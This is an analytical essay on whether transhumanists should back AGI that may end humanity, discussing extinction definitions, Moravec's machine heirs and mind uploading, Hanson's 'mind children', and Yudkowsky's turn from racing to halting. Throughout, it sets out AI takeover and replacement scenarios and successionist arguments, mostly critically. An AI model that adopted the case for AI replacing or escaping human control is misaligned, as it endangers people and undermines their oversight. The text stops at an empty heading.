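# Should humans support building artificial general intelligence if it threatens their biological survival?

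## What the question is and what counts as survival

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. The movement took shape in the 1980s, and many of its members came to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a human can, would deliver most of what they wanted. Some also think AGI could kill every human. Anyone who holds both beliefs has to decide whether to support building a technology that might end ageing but might also end the species. It is not obvious how much human extinction should trouble someone who always hoped to become something other than human.

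About 20 scientists and writers issued a Transhumanist Declaration in 1998. They wanted to overcome ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth, according to *The End Is Only the Beginning*, an essay on transhumanism in The American Scholar. Nick Bostrom, the movement's best-known academic philosopher, has described a person who feels stronger than ever on their 170th birthday and enjoys art forms that no present brain could follow. Such a person would be a posthuman, a being who descends from humans or was made by them and has capacities far beyond those of any present human. Max More, another founder of the movement, wrote in 2013 that we owe human nature no allegiance and that it is one point along an evolutionary pathway.

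The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technologies to reverse ageing would arrive in the second decade of this century, but they did not. Much of AGI's appeal is therefore that it might do the missing research. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a report mostly about the dangers of AI, lists automated medical research and enhanced human cognition among its possible benefits. People hope for even more from superintelligence, which Bostrom defined in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills.

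The danger is to people's biological survival in particular. Critch and Krueger call an AI technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far and no group of humans could stop or reverse it. Human bodies need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and narrow ranges of temperature, pressure and radiation, while machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Most of the changes a prepotent technology could make to the planet would therefore kill people, even if nobody intended it. This argument applies to a system that nobody has tried to make safe. Critch and Krueger leave open how much work on alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers or humanity intend) would lower the risk, because there is no rigorous theory of human safety on a global scale.

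Estimates of the risk are opinions, not measurements. In 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers about the long-run outcome of AI that outperforms human workers at every task. The median probability was 20% for an "extremely good" outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten. He and others define an existential catastrophe as an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, so whether an event counts as one depends on what "humanity" refers to.

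### Four things that might survive

People who talk about surviving AGI may mean the survival of individuals now alive, or of *Homo sapiens* as a biological species. Others may mean the survival of human minds, whether in brains or uploaded (copied or transferred) to computers, or of intelligent or valuable life that came from Earth, whatever it is made of.

To see how these differ, suppose that AI systems come to control the planet, every human dies, and nobody's brain was copied beforehand. The systems are conscious, and for a billion years they do science, make art and enjoy their existence more than people ever enjoyed theirs. The table compares this case with two others.

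| What has to continue | No AGI: everyone now alive dies of old age, and their descendants carry on | Everyone uploads, and the bodies die | AI replaces all humans and flourishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people now alive | Lost | Kept, if an upload is the same person as the original | Lost |
| *Homo sapiens* | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Human minds in any medium | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Intelligent life from Earth | Kept | Kept | Kept |

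The column without AGI describes the ordinary course of history, in which everyone alive today eventually dies even though humanity does not go extinct. That future is not safe for someone whose concern is their own life and the lives of people they know.

Humanity does not go extinct in the replacement scenario by Bostrom's definition, because he uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes the machines. He says that the biological concept of a species need not match what we have reason to value, and that a change that took us out of *Homo sapiens* might be very desirable, depending on what we changed into. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses a stricter definition, which counts as human both *Homo sapiens* and any descendants, even non-biological ones, with at least comparable moral status. A being has moral status if its interests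 count morally for its own sake.

The two definitions agree about the scenario as told, provided that a machine someone built counts as a descendant. They may disagree if the AI is not conscious. An AI that plans brilliantly but feels nothing is still intelligent and still from Earth, so humanity has survived on a literal reading of Bostrom's words. On Greaves and MacAskill's definition, humanity is gone if moral status requires an inner life. Bostrom can still call that outcome a disaster, because he does not equate existential catastrophe with extinction. He would also count a small human population living in misery for ever as an existential catastrophe. Ord's criterion is moral agency, and he would extend the word "humanity" to any new kind of moral agent that humans give rise to.

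The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns rejects all of these in *‘Humanity’*. She starts from cases in which the species lives on but something has plainly ended: one couple survives a catastrophe and cannot rebuild, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, or every life becomes wretched. She concludes that living human bodies are not enough for humanity to survive, which Bostrom and Ord could accept, but she holds that bodies are also necessary. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her account, the replacement scenario and universal uploading are both extinctions, even if the machines can do everything that humans can.

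Finneron-Burns admits that anyone who adds the bodily condition must explain why bodies matter. Her explanation is that we feel kinship with our own kind, so it matters to us who writes the music, whether or not it matters from the point of view of the cosmos. She also says she chose her definition partly because it reflects what many people value about humans. The same could be said of Bostrom's definition, though it reflects different values. So a definition cannot settle whether replacement would be acceptable, since each author has built an answer into it. Critch and Krueger notice the problem when they ask whether humanity is extinct if only digital emulations of people remain, but they set it aside because most present safety research would look much the same either way. That seems right for research on keeping people alive, but a decision about whether to build the successors cannot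 set the question aside.

### Going extinct and being extinct

The word "extinction" is also ambiguous. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, by the philosopher Émile Torres (2025), distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity disappears, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. A person may dread the pain of dying without fearing no longer existing, or may dread both.

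Three families of views differ on the condition Torres calls Being Extinct, and two imagined cases illustrate the differences. In the first, an AI kills everyone. In the second, an AI persuades everyone, by honest argument and without pressure, that having children is wrong, and the last people die in old age about 120 years later.

Holders of *equivalence views* think that extinction is bad only to the extent that Going Extinct is bad. On these views, the AI that kills everyone causes the worst possible catastrophe, since no event could have a higher death toll, but the harm consists entirely in the suffering and the eight billion lives cut short. Once the last person is gone, nobody is left to be harmed by the absence of people. The AI that persuades has therefore done nothing bad, as long as everyone chose freely. Whether an instant, painless killing would be bad is a harder question for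 these views, and the answer depends on whether death harms the person who dies, as most people think it does.

On *further-loss views*, Being Extinct is also bad, often far worse than the dying. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He judged the difference between the two wars to be much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would eliminate humanity's whole future. Theorists disagree about what the loss consists of. Some name future happiness, others unfinished science and art, and others the disappearance of the only moral agents known to exist. Transhumanists usually hold such views, since extinction would prevent the posthuman future. Both imagined cases are terrible on these views, including the peaceful one. Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with individual celibacy but called a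 universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

*Pro-extinctionist views* hold that human extinction would be better than survival. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, thinks it would be better if there were no people. He would welcome the outcome in which everyone freely stops having children. Like nearly all pro-extinctionists, apart from a fringe of radical environmentalists, he condemns killing. He would therefore condemn the AI that murders everyone, but would still consider the empty world it left behind better than a populated one.

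What matters about the replacement scenario depends on which of these views one holds. An equivalence theorist does not need to know whether the machines meet any definition of humanity, because on this view the only wrong is that everyone died. A further-loss theorist needs to know what the machines are like, because flourishing successors might preserve most of what extinction would otherwise destroy. Such a theorist could regard the event as the mass murder of eight billion people and still think the future intact. A pro-extinctionist like Benatar would see no gain in the replacement if the machines can suffer.

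### Whose well-being counts

The dispute between equivalence and further-loss views often rests on a disagreement about people who do not yet exist. According to a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the case for strong longtermism (the position that the far future should dominate many of our decisions) describes this as caring "about making lives good but not about making good lives". On this view, nobody is worse off for never having been born, so a lack of future generations is not much of a loss. Jan Narveson reasoned this way in 1967 and concluded that there is no duty to keep humanity going. The same reasoning gives no weight to the happiness of AI successors who do not exist yet, so it provides no reason to build them for their own sake.

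On the *total view*, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years with a steady population and lives of a century each. That is 62,500 times the eight billion now alive. If those lives would be about as good as ours, adding a 1 in 62,500 chance of extinction means an expected loss equal to the lives of everyone now alive. Someone who holds the total view therefore has reason to be extremely cautious about AGI. But they have no reason in principle to care whether the well-being belongs to humans, so replacing humans with machines might count as an improvement if machines could have more of it.

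Both views face objections. Person-affecting theorists have to address choices that determine who will exist, such as whether to create one person with a good life or a different person with a better one. A person-affecting view is "narrow" if it permits either choice and "wide" if it requires creating the person with the better life. Thornley argues in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* that narrow views lead to implausible verdicts in one set of such cases and that wide views have problems in another. A well-known objection to the total view is that it treats people as replaceable by anything that would be happier.

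### The possible answers

A transhumanist who takes the danger seriously can answer in four ways.

*Build and accept replacement.* On this view, AGI should be built even if it ends the human species, because what comes after could matter as much as we do or more. This is a form of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity and control the future. Some supporters would accept only a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence valuable enough that we should prefer it to humanity. The position assumes that it is enough for intelligent or valuable life to survive, even if humans don't.

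One argument for building AGI is that everyone now alive will die without some large advance in medicine, so a gamble on AGI may be their best chance of survival. In this argument, survival means the survival of people now alive, which closely fits a person-affecting view.

On the *delay* view, AGI is worth having, but only after enough work on safety. A longer wait means that more people die whom AGI might have saved. Finneron-Burns ends her paper with a similar conflict, between the good of humanity as a continuing whole and the good of the individuals who make it up at any one time. She does not claim to know how to weigh them.

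One answer is that nobody should build an AI that could take control of the Earth away from people. Critch and Krueger point out that humans could agree never to create such a "prepotent" system, and ask why anyone would run the risk when weaker AI might also be highly beneficial. A transhumanist can give this answer and still hope for longer life or enhanced minds, but has to expect them from slower research, perhaps too late for anyone now living.

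## Moravec's case for machine heirs and uploaded minds

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that intelligent machines would replace people and that people should welcome this. He made the case in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) and developed it in the books *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). He suggested that people who did not want to be replaced could move their minds into machines and keep up with them.

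### The takeover argument

The argument starts with human inheritance. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, adapted from *Mind Children*, describes each person as the product of a DNA tape of about a billion bits, which natural selection took some three billion years to write. Nervous systems that could learn made change faster, because an animal no longer needed a new body for each discovery. Language then let people pass their discoveries on. People now depend on a growing stock of information kept outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers. *Human Culture* (Moravec, 1989) calls this "a genetic takeover underway". The phrase comes from A. G. Cairns-Smith, who argued in a 1982 book that the Earth had already seen several such takeovers, according to *Memetic Takeover*.

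So far this is a claim about the past and present, which scientists can investigate. According to Nautilus, Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood have argued that culture has overtaken genetics as the main force in human evolution, though researchers disagree about how far the change has gone. But all the culture that researchers can study depends on living people.

Moravec then predicted that machines would carry culture without human bodies. He based his timetable on the retina. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each carrying a signal about a patch of the image ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to compute each signal. That makes a billion instructions a second. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and arrived at ten trillion instructions a second for the whole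 brain. Computing was getting 1,000 times cheaper every 20 years, so he expected a supercomputer to match the brain in a little over 20 years and a personal computer to match it in 40.

The fastest supercomputer of 2020 performed about 10¹⁷ operations a second, according to The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, which is ten thousand times what Moravec thought a brain needed. That speed did not make the machine a person, and Moravec knew that software was a separate problem. In his account, the takeover is complete only when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.

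Moravec also predicts that competition will favour machines. In 1978 he wrote that even a machine no cleverer than a person would have the advantage, because it would cost less to make and run and would never tire. The gap is wider in space, where Apollo put people on the Moon for 40 billion dollars, while Viking landed machines on Mars for one billion. A country that stopped developing technology would lose to countries that carried on. Moravec thought that if every country stopped, a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would almost certainly wipe out humanity eventually.

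Moravec's argument about one country does not rule out countries stopping together, which he dismisses as an "evil and unlikely miracle". His argument about disasters is a weak reason to hurry. Asteroids big enough to kill everyone are so rare that they give people a reason to improve their technology over thousands of years, but hardly any reason to do it within a lifetime.

Moravec's case for welcoming this outcome rests on a value judgement, since these predictions alone do not imply that anyone should welcome it. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he accepts that robots could "displace us from existence" but is not much alarmed, because he considers them our progeny and "ourselves in more potent form". He says we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". His reason, given in the 1978 article, is that everyone dies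 anyway and lives on only through children and culture, so we should rejoice to see our culture become as robust as possible. In the 1989 article, as quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he cheerfully predicts that humanity has entered its final century. The AI researcher Richard Sutton later also went from claiming that succession is inevitable to advising people not to resist it.

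This judgement also depends on Moravec's 1978 prediction that the machine civilisation would "certainly take along everything we consider important", including the information in our minds and genes, from which it could recreate humans if it had cause to. He gives no argument for "certainly". The competition he describes selects for machines that out-produce their rivals. Friendship, music or an interest in human history would last only if they helped machines do that, or if somebody built them in so firmly that competition could not erode them. Someone could therefore agree with Moravec that culture is what matters and want to stop his machines in order to protect it.

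### The retirement plan

Moravec wanted the remaining humans to live, and in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) he proposes supporting them with a pension. As robots take over industry, governments tax the robot companies and distribute the money through social security, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. Only humans can ever vote, and they write laws into the minds of the companies, including "police" clauses that oblige law-abiding machines to suppress any that go wrong. People may become superintelligent if they give up their legal status as humans, their income and their right to live on Earth. In return they get enough money for a homestead in space.

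Torres describes equivalence views, which hold that extinction is bad only if the process of going extinct is bad. On these views, a species that retired in comfort and slowly died out would have suffered little or no wrong. But Moravec's plan requires humans to control machines far more intelligent than themselves. He expects the laws to need some "tuning" before the machines follow the laws' intended spirit, but he gives little attention to this step, which is most of the alignment problem.

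He does not expect the arrangement to last, either. In the synopsis, tame superintelligences protect humans "for a while", and the future belongs to wild ones. The 1994 essay suggests the wild ones might be decent because they live indefinitely and remember billions of individuals, so a good reputation benefits them. But a reputation for fair dealing is mainly useful among parties with something to trade. Moravec also writes that a being who cannot keep up in space is "likely to be eaten", and that this may be routine for humans who stay on Earth too long before they convert.

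Retirement would not satisfy people who hoped to explore the universe themselves. In *After Life*, Moravec imagines them living for ages and "staring stupidly" at machines that try to explain their discoveries in baby talk. He thinks genetic engineering would help little, because even improved humans would be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow temperature range, and would think with neurons, which switch fewer than a thousand times a second. He therefore proposes that these people stop being biological altogether.

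### Moving a mind into a machine

Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986) describes how a mind might be moved into a computer. The patient lies awake beside a robot surgeon and a computer that is as powerful as a human brain but has no program to run. The surgeon opens the skull, scans a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface and writes a program that simulates them. The surgeon gives the simulation the same inputs as the neurons, and the patient helps to check that it behaves the same way. Then the surgeon inserts tiny relays around the clump and hands the patient a button. While the patient holds the button down, the simulation takes the place of the neurons.

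If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the neurons and starts on the next clump. By the end the skull is empty, although the patient has never lost consciousness or even a train of thought. The surgeon disconnects the old body and installs the computer in a new one.

The button is a weak test of whether the simulation preserves the patient's experience. The patient's reports come from the rest of the brain, which receives the same signals whether neurons or a simulation send them. The patient would therefore report no difference even if the simulated clump contributed nothing to experience. Moravec assumes that a good enough simulation of a mind is a mind, and pressing the button should not persuade anyone who doubts that assumption.

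Even if the simulation is conscious, it might be a different person. Moravec calls this objection the *body identity* position, which holds that a person is the material of a particular body and a copy is a deluded impostor. He prefers *pattern identity*, which holds that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He points out that people survive the replacement of their bodies' atoms over a lifetime. This is a good argument against tying a person to particular atoms, but it doesn't rule out that a person needs a living body that renews itself gradually.

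Moravec compares a person to a message. The sentence "I am not jelly" passes from his brain through a keyboard into many printed books, and he counts it as one message that survives even if some of the copies are destroyed. By the same reasoning, a machine that took someone apart and rebuilt them elsewhere from different atoms would transport them, although on the body identity view it would kill them.

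The comparison is weaker if the original brain survives, as it could if a scanner copied the whole brain without surgery. Suppose a dying woman has such a scan on Monday. Her copy wakes up in a healthy artificial body, while she stays in her hospital bed and dies on Friday.

Moravec would say that at the moment of the scan there was one person in two places, so destroying either body then would have killed nobody. But a person is also a process, and the two begin to diverge at once. He accepts that killing one after both had lived for a year would be murdering a unique human being. If the original were killed after four days, he would consider the loss small, because most of that person would survive in the copy. He calls the fear that remains an "evolutionary hangover" from a time when there was only one copy of anybody.

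This position is consistent, but it does not give the woman what she wanted. On Thursday night she still expects to die, and she will not wake up in the other body on Saturday. Unlike a page that carries a message, each copy of a person can be in pain and can dread tomorrow. Her memories, character and plans survive. Some philosophers think survival never amounts to more than this, in which case she should be largely content. But if she wanted to go on living herself, she has reason to feel cheated.

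The gradual operation seems safer only because the surgeon throws the neurons away. If the surgeon kept each clump alive and reassembled them in a second skull, the old brain would wake up there, and the patient would be in the same position as the woman in the hospital. Someone who trusts the slow method but not the instant one has to explain why it should matter whether the surgeon discards the old neurons or keeps them.

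Uploading preserves the people who are uploaded only if pattern identity, or something close to it, is true. If no such view is true, a society that uploads everyone will kill its whole population, with their consent, and the copies will sincerely report that all went well. In *Uploading*, the critic John Filiss says uploading may be the most perfect, though unintentional, method anyone has devised of wiping out the human race.

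### Merging with machines

Ray Kurzweil holds much the same view of minds as Moravec. The Atlantic notes that in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he calls himself a "patternist", someone who sees patterns of information as the fundamental reality. If a mind is such a pattern, transistors can hold it as well as neurons can.

Other proposals let people keep their brains and add machinery to them. In 1986, Moravec suggested cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and connecting a computer to the cut ends. Surgeons had already found that cutting it could treat some kinds of epilepsy with surprisingly few side effects. The computer would pass messages between the halves, learn to imitate them, add messages of its own and take over as the brain wore out. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of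 AI research, imagined placing millions of microscopic electrodes in the corpus callosum. Elon Musk's company Neuralink now works on brain implants, and its goal, in a phrase from Vox that Truthdig quotes, is "to merge human brains with AI". The attraction of merging is that AI could not leave people behind if they were part of it.

The main objection is that the human part of a hybrid would soon contribute almost nothing. In the memory experiments Minsky cites, people never learned and retained more than about two bits a second for long. At twelve hours a day for a century, that adds up to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. He also thought that artificial minds could run a million times faster than ours. A machine part that fast could do more than eleven days' thinking in every second it waited for the brain. A hybrid that waited would lose to one that didn't, so Moravec's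 argument that competition favours machines over people also applies to the machine and human parts of a single mind.

Moravec wrote in 1978 that minds that can exchange memories will end up remembering mostly other people's experiences, and "the very concept of you will become fuzzy". Filiss quotes a 1993 article in which Moravec concedes that the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human". A slow change need not amount to a death. An old woman may have little in common with the child she was at five, yet we don't think the child died. But the child's life shaped the old woman's, whereas the brain in a hybrid might just stop being part of it.

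A better reply is that the brain could set the goals while the machine does the work. The robots in Moravec's 1994 essay are organised rather like this, with powerful modules that make plans and much simpler ones that determine which outcomes are desirable. A slow human brain might fill the simpler role. But it would have to be sure that the machine pursued its goals and did not alter the brain to want something easier, which a device connected directly to neurons might be able to do. Merging therefore depends on alignment work having already succeeded. Transhumanists still disagree about whether merging is a solution, and the question came up again on a panel held by the organisation Humanity+.

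Truthdig goes further and counts merging with machines as a form of extinction. It says Musk doesn't object to humans being replaced and worries only about what will replace them. Calling a merger extinction seems unfair to someone who gets an implant and goes on living, but it is reasonable in the long run if competition would force hybrids to shed their human parts.

### Minsky and Hanson on machine descendants

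Minsky answers the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children". His argument starts from the limits of medicine. Better health care has raised the average life span but not the maximum, which he puts at about 115 years, and curing one disease after another will not stop cells from accumulating random errors. He expects people to replace their organs and then, piece by piece, their brains, until they have become machines. He therefore sees little sense in talking about "us" and "them".

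That is reasonable as a description of people who replace their own parts, provided they survive the process. But Minsky also uses Moravec's term "mind-children" for new minds that engineers would design, and these would not be a continuation of anyone now alive. He also dismisses the worry that machines might lack consciousness, which he regards as a belief in a "magical spark that has no detectable properties". If he is wrong, the robots that inherit the Earth might not experience anything.

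Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, bases his version on evolution. In *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (Brin, Hanson and Godwin, 2024), he writes that evolution has given creatures two main ways of relating to others. They treat those who live and compete alongside them as rivals, and fight stranger rivals harder. They nurture their descendants, even those who turn out very different and win conflicts with them. By "genes" Hanson means whatever codes for inherited features, including culture. *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), his earlier and longer statement of the argument, lists laughter, love, friendship, law and liberty among the "genes" that people are giving to AI. Hanson concludes that AGI is our descendant, because it does not exist yet and will inherit many of these "genes", and that we should indulge it.

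Hanson offers a parallel with space travel. Suppose people banned anyone from leaving Earth because they feared that settlers in space would one day overpower Earth's population. He thinks this would be a mistake, because the future inhabitants of both space and Earth are all our descendants, and we have no reason to take sides between them now.

The parallel fits badly if AGI arrives within the lifetime of people now living, because the people it would threaten already exist. A couple who learned that their next child would kill its older siblings would not be reassured to hear that it was also their descendant. Hanson grants in Quillette that some hostility to space might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to it. The same reasoning could apply to AGI, since nearly all parents have biological children, who are less suited than AGI to a contest between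 the two.

If AIs are our descendants because they inherit love and law, as Hanson's definition implies, then an AI that inherits neither is not a descendant in the sense that matters, and people who work on alignment worry about exactly this possibility. Hanson expects the inheritance to go well because people want AIs they can live with. He also wrote in 2023 that AIs capable of killing everyone were much more than decades away, and that they were unlikely to suddenly become inclined to do so. Indulging AGI would carry little risk if he were right, but a transhumanist who thinks AGI may well kill people cannot rely on that forecast to reach his conclusion. Hanson's point that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring one's own generation does not help either, because natural selection explains why people have some of their instincts, not which of them they ought to follow.

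### How far the comparison with children goes

Parents accept much of what Moravec and Hanson ask for. They know that they will die, that their children will hold opinions they dislike, and that power will pass to the young. Strangeness alone is a poor reason to refuse successors. Many people 300 years ago would have found present-day values shocking, but few of us think this would have entitled them to prevent our existence.

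But children normally take over as their parents grow old and die of other causes, not by killing them. Moravec's pension scheme preserves this pattern as long as humans can control the machines at the start. It does not address the worry that AGI will kill people before any pension is paid. Moravec's own assurance is modest: "Some biological children can be convinced to care for elderly parents."

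Children are also born with a human nature, including a capacity for affection, which limits how far upbringing can shape their values. That is a large part of why parents can safely let their children go their own way. An AI has only the dispositions that its design and training produce. Minsky noticed the difference and asked what mind-children should know and "who should decide their attributes", but did not answer.

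Hanson describes strict control over the values of AGI as enslavement or mind control. Those words fit overriding the wishes of an existing being much better than they fit designing a new one. Moravec pointed out in 1994 that enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance because humans have inherited needs, whereas engineers could build a robot that enjoys its role. Some people will find a contented servant sinister, but if the builders decline to choose an AI's values, it will still have values, determined by accidents of training and competition between companies.

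Couples usually decide for themselves whether to have a child and bear most of the risk, whereas a few companies or governments would decide whether to build AGI and everyone would bear the risk. When Minsky tried out his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the people there thought human lives were already long enough. These informal polls are weak evidence about the wider public. Minsky took the result as a sign that too many people are resigned to death and wondered whether such people might be dangerous, but he did not consider whether their answer gave them any say in the decision.

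## Yudkowsky's change of mind about superintelligence

Moravec never explained why machines that replaced people would keep what people value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, initially had an explanation, which was that a superintelligence would work out what was right and do it. As a teenager he set out to get one built as fast as possible. He later decided that this was a mistake, and he now campaigns for a worldwide halt. He still wants people to live much longer and become much more than they are, but he has changed his view of how intelligence relates to values.

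### The case for speed

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 post, Yudkowsky recalls opening a book by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and reading a sentence about human history reaching "a kind of singularity", after which the world would pass beyond our understanding. He thought that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, aged 17, he published the essay *Staring into the Singularity*. In *Sites*, the post that announced the essay, Yudkowsky (1996) gave its "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

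*Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the question about computing speed that opens the essay. If speed doubles every two years, what happens once AIs running on those computers do the research? Suppose each doubling takes two years of work as the researchers experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years, but the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, the speed would have passed every limit after four years.

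The calculation assumes that only the researchers' thinking speed limits research. If each new generation of chips also took six months to manufacture, progress would settle at one doubling about every six months. That would still be very fast, but the rate of progress would never become infinite.

Yudkowsky also thought delay was dangerous, because he feared people would develop weapons based on nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom, before they had a superintelligence to protect them. He expected such weapons soon, but none have appeared. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critique of his forecasting record, quotes a passage from about 1999 where he says that 100K of information from the future would be enough to give us nanotechnology "overnight".

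In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity, and in July 2000 he and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At the time, he cared little about how the AI worked. In his 2008 essay *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he wrote that the idea was to get "any superintelligence" by whatever method looked promising, preferably by all of them at once.

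### Why he thought building it could not be wrong

Yudkowsky had an answer to the objection that the machine could kill everyone. He reconstructs it from memory in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) and warns that he doesn't fully trust the reconstruction. But it fits a December 2004 mailing list message in which Yudkowsky (2004) mentions having been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences).

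The argument starts from the premise that we don't know whether life has any meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same. If it has some, we ought to find out what it is and act on it. Philosophers have not settled the question in 2,500 years, so it is probably too hard for humans, and we need a superintelligence to answer it.

If *p* is the probability that life has meaning, and *G* is the gain from building the machine if it does, then the expected gain is *p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × 0. The second term is zero, so the decision depends only on whether *G* is positive, even if *p* is tiny. Yudkowsky thought *G* was positive because the machine would discover what was right and do it.

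Anyone who warned of extinction then faced a dilemma. If the machine wiped people out, either that was the right thing to do and nobody should object, or there was no right thing to do and building the machine was no worse than anything else.

The algebra is correct, but the two cases do not cover all the possibilities. A third possibility is that no moral truth exists that every possible mind must obey, but a child's death is still bad by standards that exist in human minds. In that case value is real and depends on us, and a machine that killed everyone would destroy it.

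Adding this case can reverse the result. Suppose someone assigns a 20% probability to a morality that binds every mind, 30% to nothing mattering, and 50% to value that depends on human minds. If building the machine is worth +100 in the first case, 0 in the second and −100 in the third, the expected value is 20 + 0 − 50 = −30. Without the third case, the expected value is positive however small the probability of the first.

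Yudkowsky says he missed this because he thought of utility as a substance that outcomes contain, so he took "life is meaningless" to mean a utility of zero. But a decision depends only on the differences between outcomes. If every outcome were worth exactly 100, that possibility would have no effect on the decision, just as it would have none if every outcome were worth zero. People who would much rather live do not value the outcomes equally, whatever philosophers conclude about meaning.

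The argument also assumes that intelligence brings good motives. Yudkowsky used "should" for whatever would compel any mind to act, so a mind that discovered what it should do would automatically do it. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, another of his 2008 posts, he says he avoided asking where the machine would get its procedure for discovering morality if its programmers could not supply one. Even if each machine designed its own successor, the first would still need a standard for choosing between designs.

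Some people still defend the assumption by pointing out that evolution built humans to breed, yet humans reasoned their way to ethics. They think a machine that could reason about everything might also realise that suffering is bad. Even if it did, it might not care. People sometimes know that an act is wrong and do it without regret, and a machine might lack the sympathies that stop most of us.

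### The doubt and the halt

*That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) traces Yudkowsky's change of mind to a thought he had in 2000, that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. His theory implied that in a meaningless world there would be nothing right about respecting their wishes. But those people would have a reason, here and now, to oppose his project and support one that promised to respect their wishes. This was a justified conflict of interest over superintelligence, which he had believed nobody could have.

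Yudkowsky thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who had paid to start the institute and presumably did not want to die. He felt that someone who helps out of altruism should not come to regret it. He also had a rule that he should be able to pass a lie-detector test about his motives, so he couldn't hide the problem from Atkins.

He therefore began to work out how to give an AI a fallback morality, in case superintelligences did not get their motives from pure logic. He called this work Friendly AI and at first saw it as a precaution against an unlikely event. But to do it, he had to ask what a programmer would need to put into the machine, a question he had been able to avoid under his earlier theory.

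His plans changed much more slowly than his opinions. In 2001 he still expected the institute to start writing code as soon as it had enough money, although he had dropped an earlier plan for an open-source project. He also kept repeating the usual arguments that governments regulate technology badly. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he blames this on the way he revised his beliefs. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then a 20% chance, but each time he adjusted his reasons and kept the strategy.

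In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recounts that the halt came in late 2002. He looked again at his designs from 1997, saw what they would have done if they had worked at all, and concluded that he was not ready to build anything. He compares his earlier self to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt because they know that crashes kill people but don't really believe that they could die. Yudkowsky had likewise not really believed that the future could be lost. He now thought that a good argument for taking a risk does not make the risk smaller, and that he had to be able to say, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

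Commenters on the essay thought this rule was too strict. One pointed out that even the water-wheel has some remote chance of leading to our downfall, so the same reasoning could delay almost any invention forever. Another doubted that a human could ever be certain that an AGI would not destroy humanity. Yudkowsky replied that he was not asking for certainty. He wanted a precise definition of "Friendly" and a mathematical proof that the AI's initial design satisfied it, assuming the computer chips worked correctly.

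Nobody has achieved even that much for an AGI. The standard is absurd for water-wheels, because a bad water-wheel injures a few people and everyone else learns from the accident. It makes more sense for a machine whose first serious failure might kill everyone.

In the same discussion, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued that safety would probably take longer to solve than AGI itself, so a group that solved safety first would probably lose the race and its work would make no difference. He also thought that researchers without a concrete design would miss important things. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could add safety to a finished AI, and that researchers had to forget their rivals before they could see the problem clearly. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there was no point in being the first to build a machine that kills you.

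Nesov is right that an unsafe project gains nothing by winning. But a group that takes the time to be careful is still in danger, because somebody else's unsafe project may win first. A researcher who accepts both points can try to persuade the leading project to be careful or try to stop every project.

Yudkowsky took many years to choose the second course. In December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see organisations working on enhancing human intelligence, which he thought would need at least 100 million dollars a year to start with. But he still wanted to build AI once he knew how, and years later he told an interviewer that self-improving AI was the best means to his goals. He stopped his own project in 2002 but did not call for everyone to stop until about two decades later.

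### Intelligence and goals

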